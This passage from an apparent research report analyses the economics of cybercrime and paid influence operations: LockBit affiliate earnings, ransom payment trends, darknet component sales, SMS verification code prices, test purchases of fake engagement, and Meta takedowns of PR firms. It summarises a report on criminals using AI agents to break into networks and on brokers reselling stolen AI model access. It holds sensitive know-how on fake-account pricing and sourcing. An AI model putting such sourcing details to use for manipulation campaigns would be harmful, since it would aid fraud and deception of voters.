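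| Negotiated with a victim | 119 |
| Negotiated but apparently never received a ransom | 39 |
| Apparently earned nothing, including those who never negotiated | up to 114 |

At least 80 affiliates, or about 41%, received some money. The rest had paid thousands to join and apparently received nothing. The agency had an obvious interest in making LockBit look like a bad deal for affiliates, but the pattern is plausible because so few attacks led to negotiation. Computer Weekly reports that LockBit carried out more than 7,000 attacks from June 2022 onwards and that at least 2,110 victims negotiated to some degree.

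These numbers suggest that renting criminal tools does not reliably turn novices into capable criminals. All affiliates had access to the same software, so the difference between those who earned money and those who didn't must have come from something LockBit did not supply, such as skill at getting into networks, patience in negotiation or luck.

After the seizure, the number of active affiliates fell to 69. LockBit rebuilt its platform, and in May 2025 someone hacked it and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the leaked data, which cover a little over four months. The platform had 75 users, and its administrators had labelled 62 of them "newbie", five "verified" and one "scammer". By then, LockBit was offering a junior membership for $777. Only 12 of the 2,338 Bitcoin addresses created for that fee had received any money, although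 other recruits may have paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

Castaño and colleagues found 19 addresses in the negotiation chats that had received payments, worth 6.77 bitcoin in total, or roughly $700,000 at the exchange rate the study uses. Even after police had raided, sanctioned and mocked the group, it was still dividing its income as it had publicly promised, with 19–20% in most cases going almost at once to an address belonging to the group.

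The chats also record several disputes. Some victims paid and then complained that they could not recover their files. One victim, attacked by the rival group RansomHub, was puzzled to be negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate had switched groups and taken the victim's data along. In terms of the five market tests, affiliates seem to treat ransomware operators as interchangeable, which they can do because they own the valuable asset, the hold over a particular victim.

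LockBit's earnings fell as its reputation declined. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects estimates that put the average payout at about $53,000 per attack in the United States from 2020 to May 2023, $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. The downward trend is clear enough, although the estimates come from different sources and may not measure exactly the same thing.

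### The ransomware market since the police operations

The police also disrupted ALPHV, another leading group, in December 2023. FinCEN counted about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for incidents in 2023 and $734 million for 2024. The number of incidents barely changed, falling from 1,512 to 1,476. These totals include some attempted payments and leave out anything that banks and other financial firms did not report.

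Chainalysis, which traces payments on the blockchain, puts the 2024 total higher, at $892 million. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the company's 2025 figure as $820 million, which will probably rise as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Attackers claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but only about 28% of victims paid. Some groups invent victims or repost old ones, so the true rise in attacks may be smaller.

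The market has also fragmented, and the people who worked under a few large brands now work under many small ones or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that as many as 85 groups may now be active. "Lone wolf" attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, at 17%, followed by the data-theft group ShinyHunters at 12% and the ransomware group Akira at 8%. Seizures have thus reduced revenue more than they have reduced the number of attackers.

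Attackers are also encrypting data less often. *Out of the Crypt*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found encryption in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, compared with around 90% or more in earlier years. In the other cases, the criminals only stole data and charged for a promise to delete it.

When criminals steal data without locking it, the victim is paying for them to delete it, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. A victim whose files are locked can at least ask for proof that they can be recovered, and LockBit's affiliates would decrypt a few files for free. When police took over LockBit's servers, they found data from victims who had paid to have it destroyed. Deletion is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't verify it even after paying, and victims increasingly refuse to pay for it. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion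 groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 23% of all victims in Coveware's cases paid in the third quarter of 2025, but only 19% of those who had suffered data theft alone. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15%. Distrust is only part of the explanation, since a company can keep operating when its data has been copied but not locked.

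### What criminals could buy on anonymous markets

If specialists supply every part of an attack, a newcomer should be able to buy the parts and assemble one. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Plug and Prey?* on eight anonymous online marketplaces, from the original Silk Road in 2011 to AlphaBay in 2017. They chose these markets because, according to Williamson's theory, strangers who trade once and never meet can only deal in standard goods, so anything criminals have commoditised should appear there.

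The researchers first listed the components that common criminal businesses need. They then trained a classifier to sort about 44,000 listings for digital and miscellaneous goods. They estimated sales from customer reviews, counting each review as one purchase at the price on the day of the review. This gives a minimum estimate of sales, since many buyers leave no review.

| Component | Listings | Sellers | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
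|---|---|---|---|
| Cashing out (mostly stolen card details) | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | 293 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | 216 | $97,280 |
| Phone numbers and accounts | 261 | 148 | $74,587 |
| Malware, including ransomware | 310 | 162 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 125 | 79 | $46,904 |
| Exploits for software flaws | 115 | 75 | $17,603 |
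| Remote-control tools | 105 | 65 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | 75 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | $1,182 |

Cashing out brought in about 93% of the $8.5 million total. All the other components together earned some $610,000 in six years. Van Wegberg and colleagues found no listings for three things that criminals are known to need: code that alters a victim's banking pages, malicious JavaScript, and "customer service" for dealing with victims. Even where a category had sellers, the choice was often narrow. For instance, sellers of phone services offered numbers and hacked accounts, but none offered to make the calls that trick victims.

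Much of the trade did not involve supplying other criminals. Consumers spent nearly $7 million on goods such as fake documents, how-to guides and stolen streaming accounts. Buyers spent another $5.8 million on custom listings, which a seller creates for one buyer. Some of these were for unusual quantities of ordinary goods, but the revenue from custom listings suggests that many buyers wanted something the standard listings did not offer.

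Van Wegberg and colleagues compare these sums with the FBI's estimate that ransomware made more than $1 billion in 2016. The markets sold malware, ways to distribute it and ways to cash out, but sales of these components grew only slowly. If the components were all that newcomers needed, profits on that scale should have attracted them and sales should have soared, so the researchers infer that something essential was still hard to buy.

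One weakness of this argument is that a component can be essential and still earn little if many sellers compete to supply it. For example, access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware groups received, yet many attacks depend on them. Low revenue is better evidence of a bottleneck when the component is also missing or available in only a few versions, as with the missing customer service.

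The study leaves out a good deal of ransomware and most booters, because it covers sites built for single purchases, which don't suit affiliate programmes or subscriptions, and because Russian-speaking criminals often trade elsewhere. It also ends in 2017. Still, the more recent market in network access is similar in that only part of it is close to a commodity. Chainalysis quotes Darkweb IQ's finding that the average price fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 three years later because cheap, limited access flooded the market. Access that gives control of a large company's network still sells at a premium.

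Vendors in markets with separate products are not always specialised. A 2020 follow-up study by van Wegberg, van Eeten and others found that a few vendors made most of the sales and that they sold a range of products, including hosting and malware, according to Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology. Cybercrime, the model for claims that influence operations have become modular, is therefore itself only partly commoditised.

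### Sharing a ransom and charging a fee

Ransomware operators and affiliates can work together without much trust because their joint product is money. Both know what the victim paid and can check the transaction on a public ledger, so splitting the payment by percentage replaces most of the managing that someone would otherwise have to do.

Suppose a quarter of the victims an affiliate negotiates with pay $150,000 each. With an 80% share, the affiliate earns an average of $30,000 per negotiation and the operators earn $7,500. An incompetent affiliate who never gets a ransom earns nothing and costs the operators very little. The operators therefore don't need to supervise affiliates or even judge their ability beforehand, and can let in dozens of newcomers for $777 each and see who succeeds. The affiliates bear the cost of failure, and 114 of them apparently earned nothing.

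An influence firm earns a fee from its client and can share it with subcontractors. A share of the fee doesn't reward good work, though, because the amount doesn't depend on how well the posts were written or how convincing the fake personas were. The firm also can't base pay on the campaign's effect, since even the client can't tell what effect it had. An agency that hires strangers must therefore either pay them for something it can count, such as posts, or supervise them closely. The Philippine strategists whom Ong and Cabañes interviewed assembled their own teams, which makes supervision easier.

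Clients of influence firms also bear more of the risk of failure, because a firm can still collect its fee if its campaign achieves nothing, while a ransomware affiliate would go unpaid. Influence firms therefore have less reason to find out whether their methods work, and buyers can learn little about a firm's effectiveness from its survival in the market.

Some influence work produces measurable revenue. A client who has bet against a company's shares knows exactly how much the bet made, and Arroyo and colleagues describe sellers who take a share of the client's gains. If the argument here is right, partnerships like those in ransomware should be more common in financial manipulation than in politics. Even then, the partners would have to agree on how much of the fall in the share price they caused.

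### AI and the need for partners

Cybercrime, the comparison case here, is also changing. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

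One hacker, working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a platform that manages political campaigns. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same attacker collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic notes that the people directing such attacks often did not understand the systems they were attacking. Previously, a criminal without that knowledge needed a partner who had it.

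Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says that they are not typical. Its estimate of how many people the same attacks would previously have needed is an expert judgement made without a comparison group. Its earlier study used a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. Most of these users had AI do the work of a developer, and far fewer had it do the work of a skilled intruder. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and Anthropic cannot observe criminals who run open-weight models.

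Market data show less change so far. Access brokers earned about as much in 2025 as in 2024, which would be surprising if most attackers could now do without them. The large share of lone wolves in Coveware's data fits Anthropic's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that police broke up the big groups and their affiliates went independent. Several of the largest ransoms in the second quarter of 2026 went to a group called Silent Ransom, which phoned law firm employees while posing as IT support. Some of its members also walked into the firms' offices.

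In Stigler's terms, AI lets a small firm take back work that it once had to buy from a specialist. But it has also created a new specialist trade. Anthropic found criminal groups that do little except steal access to AI models, which brokers resell to other attackers. A lone operator who no longer needs a programmer may still depend on a supplier of stolen computing power.

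## Price data and test purchases of fake accounts and engagement

More than a dozen websites openly sell the SMS codes needed to open fake accounts, at prices that change daily. A team at Cambridge University has published those prices since July 2024, so SMS verification is now the best-measured stage of the influence supply chain. For the later stages, the best evidence comes from researchers who made test purchases to see what sellers delivered.

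### How the Cambridge index works

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) automatically collects prices and stock levels from the sellers. Each price is for one code for one platform, from a phone number in one country. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the first public version covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories. In December 2025, Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and two colleagues published an analysis in *Science* covering the year to July 2025.

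The team identified seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. Four of these supply the index at any one time, with others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. A seller qualifies only if the index's software can freely read its prices and stock, and if its codes are similar in quality to other sellers'. The team excluded the second-busiest site because it required a login, charged more and served retail customers. The index is therefore closer to a wholesale price, so a first-time buyer would probably pay more.

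The traffic figures also suggest a concentrated market. In spring 2023, one of the seventeen sites drew about 44% of their combined traffic, and the top three drew 75%. COTSI identifies three of the top ten as suspected resellers of other sellers' codes. As with booters, there are fewer independent suppliers than storefronts.

COTSI weights its averages by the number of codes on offer. If one seller lists 900,000 codes at 10 cents and another lists 100,000 at 60 cents, the index price is 15 cents, not the 35 cents a simple average would give. The weighting makes sense if stock roughly tracks sales, but nobody outside these businesses can see their sales. A seller with a huge stock of cheap codes that nobody wants would pull the average down.

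The researchers also bought some codes. Their attempts to verify American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap came from the type of phone number. Businesses can rent virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand, but many platforms now recognise and refuse them. Numbers on physical SIM cards are harder to detect because they look like any other customer's. If both sellers posted a price of ten cents and gave no refunds, a working code would actually cost about 48 cents from the first and 11 cents from the second.

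### Why prices differ

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| Turkey | $2.54 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify, Grindr | $0.08 |

The figure for Turkey comes from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), and the rest come from the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy them. Where anyone can buy a cheap SIM card without ID, a verification code costs almost nothing.

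The cost of a card does not determine the price of any single code, however, because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Dek describes sellers who recover the cost of the card from apps in high demand and then profit from many less popular ones. At the average prices above, a seller who paid $2 for a card would get nearly all of it back from one WhatsApp code and one Telegram code. The seller could then profitably sell codes for a shoe shop or a dating app at a few cents each. Political customers benefit from cards that scammers, gamers and bargain hunters have largely paid for, as one would expect from Stigler's argument.

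A SIM card can also verify several accounts on the same platform. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this using older published prices for Google accounts, 14 cents for a code and 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card bought in bulk. If each card verifies five accounts, the cost falls to between 3 and 8 cents per account. With three accounts per card, even the most expensive card costs no more per account than a code. The model leaves out equipment and labour, but it suggests that a SIM farm may be cheaper than buying codes for anyone who needs many accounts for a long time.

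A WhatsApp code costs ten times as much as an Instagram code, but SIM costs cannot explain the difference because the same card can supply both. The reason may be higher demand or stricter enforcement, since sellers have to charge more when a platform rejects many numbers or allows each number to be used only once. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) partly attributes high prices for finished accounts to enforcement. The effects of demand and enforcement cannot be separated using price alone, which is also the main difficulty with using prices to detect political campaigns.

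### Prices before elections

Dek and colleagues examined the price and stock of codes for eight large platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of WhatsApp codes rose by an average of 15% and that of Telegram codes by 12%. They found no link between elections and code prices for Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, LinkedIn or Google.

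The team thinks influence operations probably caused the rises. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator posing as a local voter needs a local number. A Facebook account can come from any country, so an election doesn't necessarily raise the price of local numbers for Facebook.

A case from X supports the second half of this explanation. Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* describes more than 550 fake accounts that amplified divisive content around the Dutch election of October 2025. People in West Africa ran most of them, and investigators traced at least 225 to Nigeria. Some of the same accounts reappeared before Hungary's election in April 2026. Whoever ran this network did not need to buy Dutch or Hungarian phone numbers, or new accounts for the second election.

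The first half is harder to establish. Prices rise when demand grows or when goods become harder to supply, and WhatsApp and Telegram may tighten their checks before elections. The number of codes sold would distinguish between these explanations, since extra demand should increase sales and stricter checks should reduce them. But the index records only prices and stock, and stock could fall in either case.

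The results are evidence against some other explanations. If governments had made SIM cards scarcer before elections, prices should have risen on all eight platforms, because the codes come from the same cards. Coincidence is also fairly unlikely. If each platform independently had a 5% chance of showing a false rise, two or more of the eight would show one about 6% of the time. The two platforms where prices rose are also the two where a local number matters. This is further evidence against coincidence, though it would be stronger if the researchers had predicted it in advance.

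If new buyers pushed up prices, they were not necessarily running covert campaigns. Parties also send bulk messages openly, and fraudsters can use an election as bait. Some kind of political demand is still the most natural explanation for the pattern, but the prices do not show who was buying or what they did with the accounts. The increase is also too small to deter anyone, since at the worldwide average price, 15% adds about $150 to the cost of a thousand WhatsApp accounts.

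### SIM-farm bans and raids

The Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards could make manipulation more expensive, and a British ban will soon test this. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, bans possessing or supplying SIM farms. Baldock (2026) reports in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* that the ban was taking effect in early November. The offence carries an unlimited fine in England and Wales, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* explains which uses of multi-SIM devices are still legitimate. British codes averaged ten cents before the ban, so any effect should be easy to see, but a month is too short to judge it.

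After Russia banned people from registering accounts for third parties, sellers suspended sales of verification codes for Russian numbers from September 2025. The same sellers, many apparently run by Russian speakers, kept selling codes for other countries. Buyers who wanted Facebook accounts could choose another country, but those who wanted to pose as Russians on Telegram lost these suppliers. A ban in one country should therefore have the most effect on apps where the phone number is visible, at least until many countries adopt similar laws.

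Police have also raided SIM farms. In September 2026, Mumbai police arrested three people accused of supplying WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters abroad and seized 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets (Apraj, *Mumbai Cyber Crime*, 2026). Two months later, police found 4,450 SIM cards at a farm in Riga (15min, *Rygoje išaiškinta „botų“ ferma*, 2026). Baldock reports eight arrests in Britain and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details.

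These reports count arrests and equipment but give no prices or stock levels from before and after the raids, so the effect on the market is unknown. It could be larger than the number of cards suggests, because if each card in Riga could verify one account on each of 300 platforms, the farm could have supplied over 1.3 million codes. The effect could also be brief, since booters often returned within days of a seizure and a SIM farm's owner can buy new cards. Researchers would need to follow prices for months to learn whether a raid had reduced supply for more than a short time.

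### What €252 bought in 2025

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see whether platforms remove it. Between September and November 2025, its researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts with no political content and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. Including followers, the total was over 100,000. The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement.

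Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report a cost of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per unit. They give the same figure for a separate experiment with adverts, so it's unclear exactly what each cost. But the ten cryptocurrency payments they traced totalled about $230, which suggests that €252 is the right order of magnitude. In an earlier round, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for about 54,000 units.

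The researchers then checked how much of the purchased engagement remained. The trade publication PPC Land lists the prices for a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers.

| Platform | Price of a basket | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €12.08 | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | €12.05 | 55% | 44% |
| VKontakte (Russian network) | €3.52 | 96% | 30% |
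| Facebook | €2.73 | 39% | 21% |
| TikTok | €2.36 | 4% | 17% or 32% |
| Instagram | €1.73 | 22% | 16% |
| Bluesky | €1.41 | 55% | 0% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok. If the lower is correct, the seven platforms rank in the same order by price and by the share of engagement they removed. This is what one would expect if sellers passed on the cost of replacing what platforms delete, though seven platforms are too few to prove much. Removal also means that buyers pay more than the posted price for engagement that lasts. If these removal rates apply equally to everything in a basket, a basket's worth of engagement that survives four weeks costs about €28 on X and €2 on Instagram.

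Platforms often deleted fake accounts without removing the engagement those accounts had produced. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but less than a third of the engagement, and Bluesky removed over half the accounts but none of the engagement. Customers therefore kept most or all of the engagement they had paid for, while sellers lost the accounts. On most platforms that loss is small. An Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents, an X account 1.3 cents and a Facebook account 8.6 cents, but a VKontakte account cost 71.5 cents.

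An Instagram account thus cost far less than the average Instagram code in the Cambridge index. Account sellers presumably use the cheapest numbers available or spread the cost of a card over several accounts. Some of the accounts may also be very poor quality.

Accounts already set up to run adverts cost far more than ordinary ones. PPC Land reports a price of €12.93 for a YouTube advertising account and €0.07 for an ordinary one. On Facebook, the prices were €1.44 and €0.09. Unlike ordinary accounts, advertising accounts can pay the platform to find an audience. The researchers got 206,234 views with about €130 of advertising from such accounts.

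They then spent another €121 on fake comments for the adverts. After three days, posts on Instagram had received 340% of the comments ordered, on X about 25%, on YouTube 21%, on Facebook under 1% and on TikTok none.

### Did the shops sell AI-written comments?

The researchers used AI to write half of their own posts and bought the same amount of engagement for these as for the ones they wrote by hand. Engagement reached the AI posts faster on X and Instagram and more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, with no obvious pattern. The test concerned the posts rather than the comments.

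Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues draw their findings on AI-written comments from a separate analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. Older bots posted repetitive text on their own pages and mostly interacted with each other. The newer accounts Cyabra studied leave short comments under posts by journalists and influencers. The comments match the tone and subject of those posts, appear in several languages and use few hashtags. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles in the online discussion as fake, and many of those shifted blame away from Russia or attacked Poland's leaders.

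These accounts may belong to a different trade, since Cyabra did not show that anyone had bought them from an engagement seller. Its classification relies on its own software and analysts, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that bots have become sophisticated. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues do not describe the wording of the 17,553 comments they bought for their ordinary posts. Their experiment is good evidence that fake comments are cheap, but it does not show whether ordinary engagement sellers now offer convincing ones.

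### What the sellers earn

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the ten payments. Six went to payment services that mix many customers' money, so outsiders cannot trace them without the service's help. The other four went to addresses that appeared to belong to individual sellers, so the investigators could add up everything those addresses had received. The labels below do not necessarily indicate where a seller is based.

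| Seller | Period to October 2025 | Payments | Total received | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | 26 months | 681 | $265,261 | $390 |
| UK2 | 28 months | 1,307 | $123,714 | $95 |
| US1 | 30 months | 42 | $36,152 | $861 |
| UK1 | 10 months | 77 | $7,808 | $101 |

These revenue figures are minimums, because a seller can use many addresses. The averages may overstate the size of a typical order, because most of RU1's money arrived through a payment service that may have bundled several customers' orders, and because some customers probably deposit money to spend later.

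RU1 received about $10,000 a month, more than Asylum Stresser but less than VDO. This supports the comparison with booters, which also earn modest sums from huge volumes of activity. RU1's receipts peaked in 2024, when many countries held elections, and then fell sharply. This could reflect political demand, but the data would look the same if RU1 had told customers to pay at another address.

The comparison is weaker on payment methods. Most booter customers gave up when they could no longer use PayPal, whereas Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe cryptocurrency as the engagement sellers' main form of payment. These sellers may have more professional customers, who will put up with the inconvenience of cryptocurrency. If so, police and banks would gain less from cutting off card payments than they did with booters.

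### Hiring two sellers for opposing campaigns

Likes and accounts are only parts of a campaign. The marketplaces that Gouliev surveyed also advertised amplification and targeting, but a survey of offers can't show whether the sellers deliver these services.

In a 2019 test, the security company Recorded Future hired two sellers from Russian-language criminal forums, one to promote a fictitious company and the other to ruin it. Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence* calls the sellers Raskolnikov and Doctor Zhivago. The researchers approached one seller as the owner of a new business and the other as a competitor with a grudge.

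For $1,850, the seller Raskolnikov opened social media accounts for the company, gathered over 100 followers for each and placed two articles praising it, one of them in a newspaper almost a century old. The articles were in poor English, and the researchers sent them back several times.

Doctor Zhivago charged $4,200 and claimed to employ journalists, editors, translators and hackers. The articles accused the company of manipulating its staff but did not quite allege a crime. Older fake accounts posted links to the articles, newer ones reposted the links, and some accounts befriended people in the country where the company supposedly operated. Doctor Zhivago also offered to report the company to the police for human trafficking.

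Both campaigns were running within a month. Recorded Future had chosen two of the more sophisticated sellers, so this doesn't show how often sellers in general cheat. The target was also easy, because an unknown company has no customers to defend it and no existing coverage to compete with the new articles. Changing voters' minds about a sitting mayor is much harder, and Recorded Future did not measure whether anybody believed the stories.

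The price lists still show which parts of a campaign were expensive. An article of up to 1,000 characters cost $15 from Zhivago and $45 from Raskolnikov. Getting an article published cost from $100 on an obscure site to several thousand dollars on a well-known one. Raskolnikov quoted $49,440 for the Financial Times, but nobody tested the offer. Three years before ChatGPT, access to an audience therefore cost far more than writing.

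Six websites appear on both sellers' lists, and Zhivago charged at least 2.2 times as much as Raskolnikov for each. Both sellers were probably middlemen for the same placements. Zhivago may have charged more because editors are warier of hostile articles, or because an established reputation on the forums allowed a higher margin. In a commodity market, competition should have narrowed the gap, but buyers would have had trouble comparing prices because each seller sent its list privately or during a negotiation.

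### Scores on the five market tests

| Test | SMS verification | Ready-made accounts | Engagement | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately traded stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly. Sellers price the parts separately but run the campaign themselves |
| Standard product | Mostly, for a given country and platform | Partly. Accounts differ in age and in whether they can run adverts | Yes. Shops sell fixed packages | No. The client and seller agree each story |
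| Posted price | Yes, updated daily | Yes | Yes | For the parts, but the whole depends on the client's aims |
| Interchangeable sellers | Partly. Success rates ranged from 21% to over 90% | Probably | Yes. Researchers ordered from ten sellers | Hardly. Prices and quality of writing differed widely |
| Quality the buyer can check | Yes. The code works or it doesn't | Partly. Buyers can log in but don't know how long the account will last | Partly. Buyers can count it at once but must wait to see what survives | Publication yes, effect no |

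SMS verification and engagement come closest to being commodities. Buyers can check verification more easily than engagement, because the platform accepts or rejects a code within seconds. The large differences in success rates are surprising, since buyers should quickly abandon a seller whose codes fail four times in five. Perhaps that seller refunds failures, or its codes work more often on other platforms.

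Buyers can purchase standard products such as accounts and followers separately, but the same business may sell several of them. The University of Cambridge describes large sellers as one-stop shops that take bulk orders for both accounts and followers and provide customer support. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied websites that offer disposable phone numbers to the public and found that some of their operators were strongly tied to markets for phone-verified accounts. The criminal marketplaces that van Wegberg and colleagues studied follow the same pattern.

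The campaign column is based on only two purchases, both from 2019. Both times, the client set the objective, reviewed the articles and sent them back for correction. A buyer who could not do this would have needed a better seller or accepted worse work. Recorded Future showed that a stranger could order a small campaign from a menu, which is more than the interviews with Philippine strategists suggest. The sellers still had to assemble the campaign.

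### Buyers and sellers outside the data

Most customers in these markets have no political aim. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues looked at what else their purchased accounts had been promoting, and found mainly cryptocurrency scams and commercial advertising. The political content served many causes. Accounts on X amplified attacks on the Democratic Party, accounts on Bluesky followed critics of Donald Trump, and others followed Indian politicians or promoted China's military strength. Some of this activity may not have had a political client, because fake accounts can follow popular pages without anyone paying for it.

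Changes in the price of likes or codes will therefore mostly reflect what scammers and marketers are doing. A political client usually buys too little to move the price, which is one reason the absence of an election effect on Facebook or X prices doesn't show that no political clients were buying.

Large state operations may not appear in the data. Dek thinks that they often rely on their own closed infrastructure, although he suspects that they outsource some work to smaller sellers. By the arithmetic in *Identity Amortization*, owning SIM cards becomes cheaper than buying codes once each card serves several accounts, which gives states a reason to supply themselves. *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, argues however that cybercriminals often provide the technical infrastructure behind foreign influence operations. A state could well rent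 servers from criminals while running its own SIM farm. It could then register thousands of local WhatsApp accounts before an election without buying any codes, so the registrations would not affect the Cambridge index.

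## Takedown reports by platforms and governments

Takedown reports describe influence operations that a platform, AI developer or government has removed or exposed. They complement price data and test purchases, which show what sellers offer but rarely show a client's whole campaign. A report may name the firm responsible for an operation and occasionally shows where that firm got its accounts or content.

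### How Meta finds a network and traces its owner

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published reports on influence operations since 2017. Its rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" covers accounts that work together under false identities. Investigators judge this deception rather than the content of the posts, so a network that posts only true statements can still break the rule.

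Meta's staff sometimes find leads for an investigation while searching a region for suspicious activity, and other companies sometimes pass leads on. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network it investigated after a tip from Google, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network it found through information from OpenAI. Investigators then look for related accounts. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) explains that platforms can compare internet addresses, login patterns and devices, which outside researchers cannot see.

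After removing a network, Meta publishes the number of accounts and pages, the number of followers, the target countries, the operators' spending on adverts and a summary of the content. It also shares technical traces such as web domains, which other investigators can use to look for the same operators elsewhere.

Identifying the operators is harder. The private signals may lead to a country, to particular people or to the company that employs them, but they don't include the contract with the client. For example, the August 2026 report covers an Israeli network of 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four pages. The network ran partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and posted anti-immigrant material in France, Britain and Australia. Meta linked it to individuals in Israel and judged that they were probably working for several clients,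 but didn't name the clients or a firm.

### How many operations were the work of firms

Meta's early takedown totals combine commercial firms with other operators. Facebook's *Threat Report Combating Influence Operations* counts more than 150 operations removed between 2017 and 2020 and lists "commercial entities" among those responsible. USC (2021) quotes the company's estimate that locals ran about half of these operations, including political campaigns, parties and private firms. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, told reporters that most of the activity came from people motivated by money, according to Carrier Management (2021). But he was also counting scammers and fraudsters, so his statement is weak evidence about political work for clients. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* counted 147 takedowns by Facebook and Twitter from 2018 to 2020 and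 found that political actors were increasingly outsourcing such operations.

The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, which an outside compiler built from 71 of Meta's reports, lists 214 operations from April 2018 to the end of 2025. At least 22 of them carry its code for a public relations or marketing firm: three from 2019, eight from 2020, six from 2021, two from 2022 and three from 2024. The true number is higher, because the compiler left the code off some obvious cases, such as a group of Turkish social media agencies that Meta caught in 2023.

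These 22 operations make up about a tenth of the list, but they spent about $10.1 million on adverts, about 45% of all the spending recorded. Three firms caught in the summer of 2020 account for two thirds of the $10.1 million. The shares are approximate because a few operations appear on the list twice and others are missing. For instance, the list has 36 Russian operations up to the end of 2025, while Meta had counted 53 Russian networks by August 2026.

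The drop after 2021 doesn't necessarily mean firms were doing less, because they may have moved to other platforms or become harder to identify. A network without a named owner, like the Israeli one, is also easy to miss in a count of firms.

### Ten firms compared

The table below shows what each of ten firms seems to have done itself and what it bought. The first nine rows are based mainly on the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, and the last on the French investigation described in the next part. Spending means what the operators paid Meta for adverts, which may be much less than what the client paid the firm.

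| Firm and year exposed | Base | Client | Apparently done in-house | Bought in | Adverts on Meta | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes Group, 2019 | Israel | Unknown | Fake accounts, invented local news | Adverts | $812,000 | Meta banned it |
| New Waves, 2019 and 2020 | Egypt | Unknown. Content praised the United Arab Emirates | Fake accounts, invented local news | Adverts | $167,000, then under $48,500 | Meta caught it again after six months |
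| Panda, 2019 | Georgia | Georgian Dream government | Fake accounts, attacks on the opposition | Adverts | Under $316,000 | Meta banned it |
| Postmen DA, 2020 | Ukraine | Unknown. Content covered several rival politicians | Fake accounts, posts | Adverts | $1.91 million | Meta removed the network |
| Estraterra, 2020 | Canada | Unknown. Content covered Latin American elections | Fake accounts, posts | Adverts, perhaps consultants in Ecuador | $1.38 million | Meta banned it |
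| CLS Strategies, 2020 | United States | Bolivian government, for its declared work | Pages posing as citizen groups and fact-checkers | Adverts | $3.6 million | Meta banned it |
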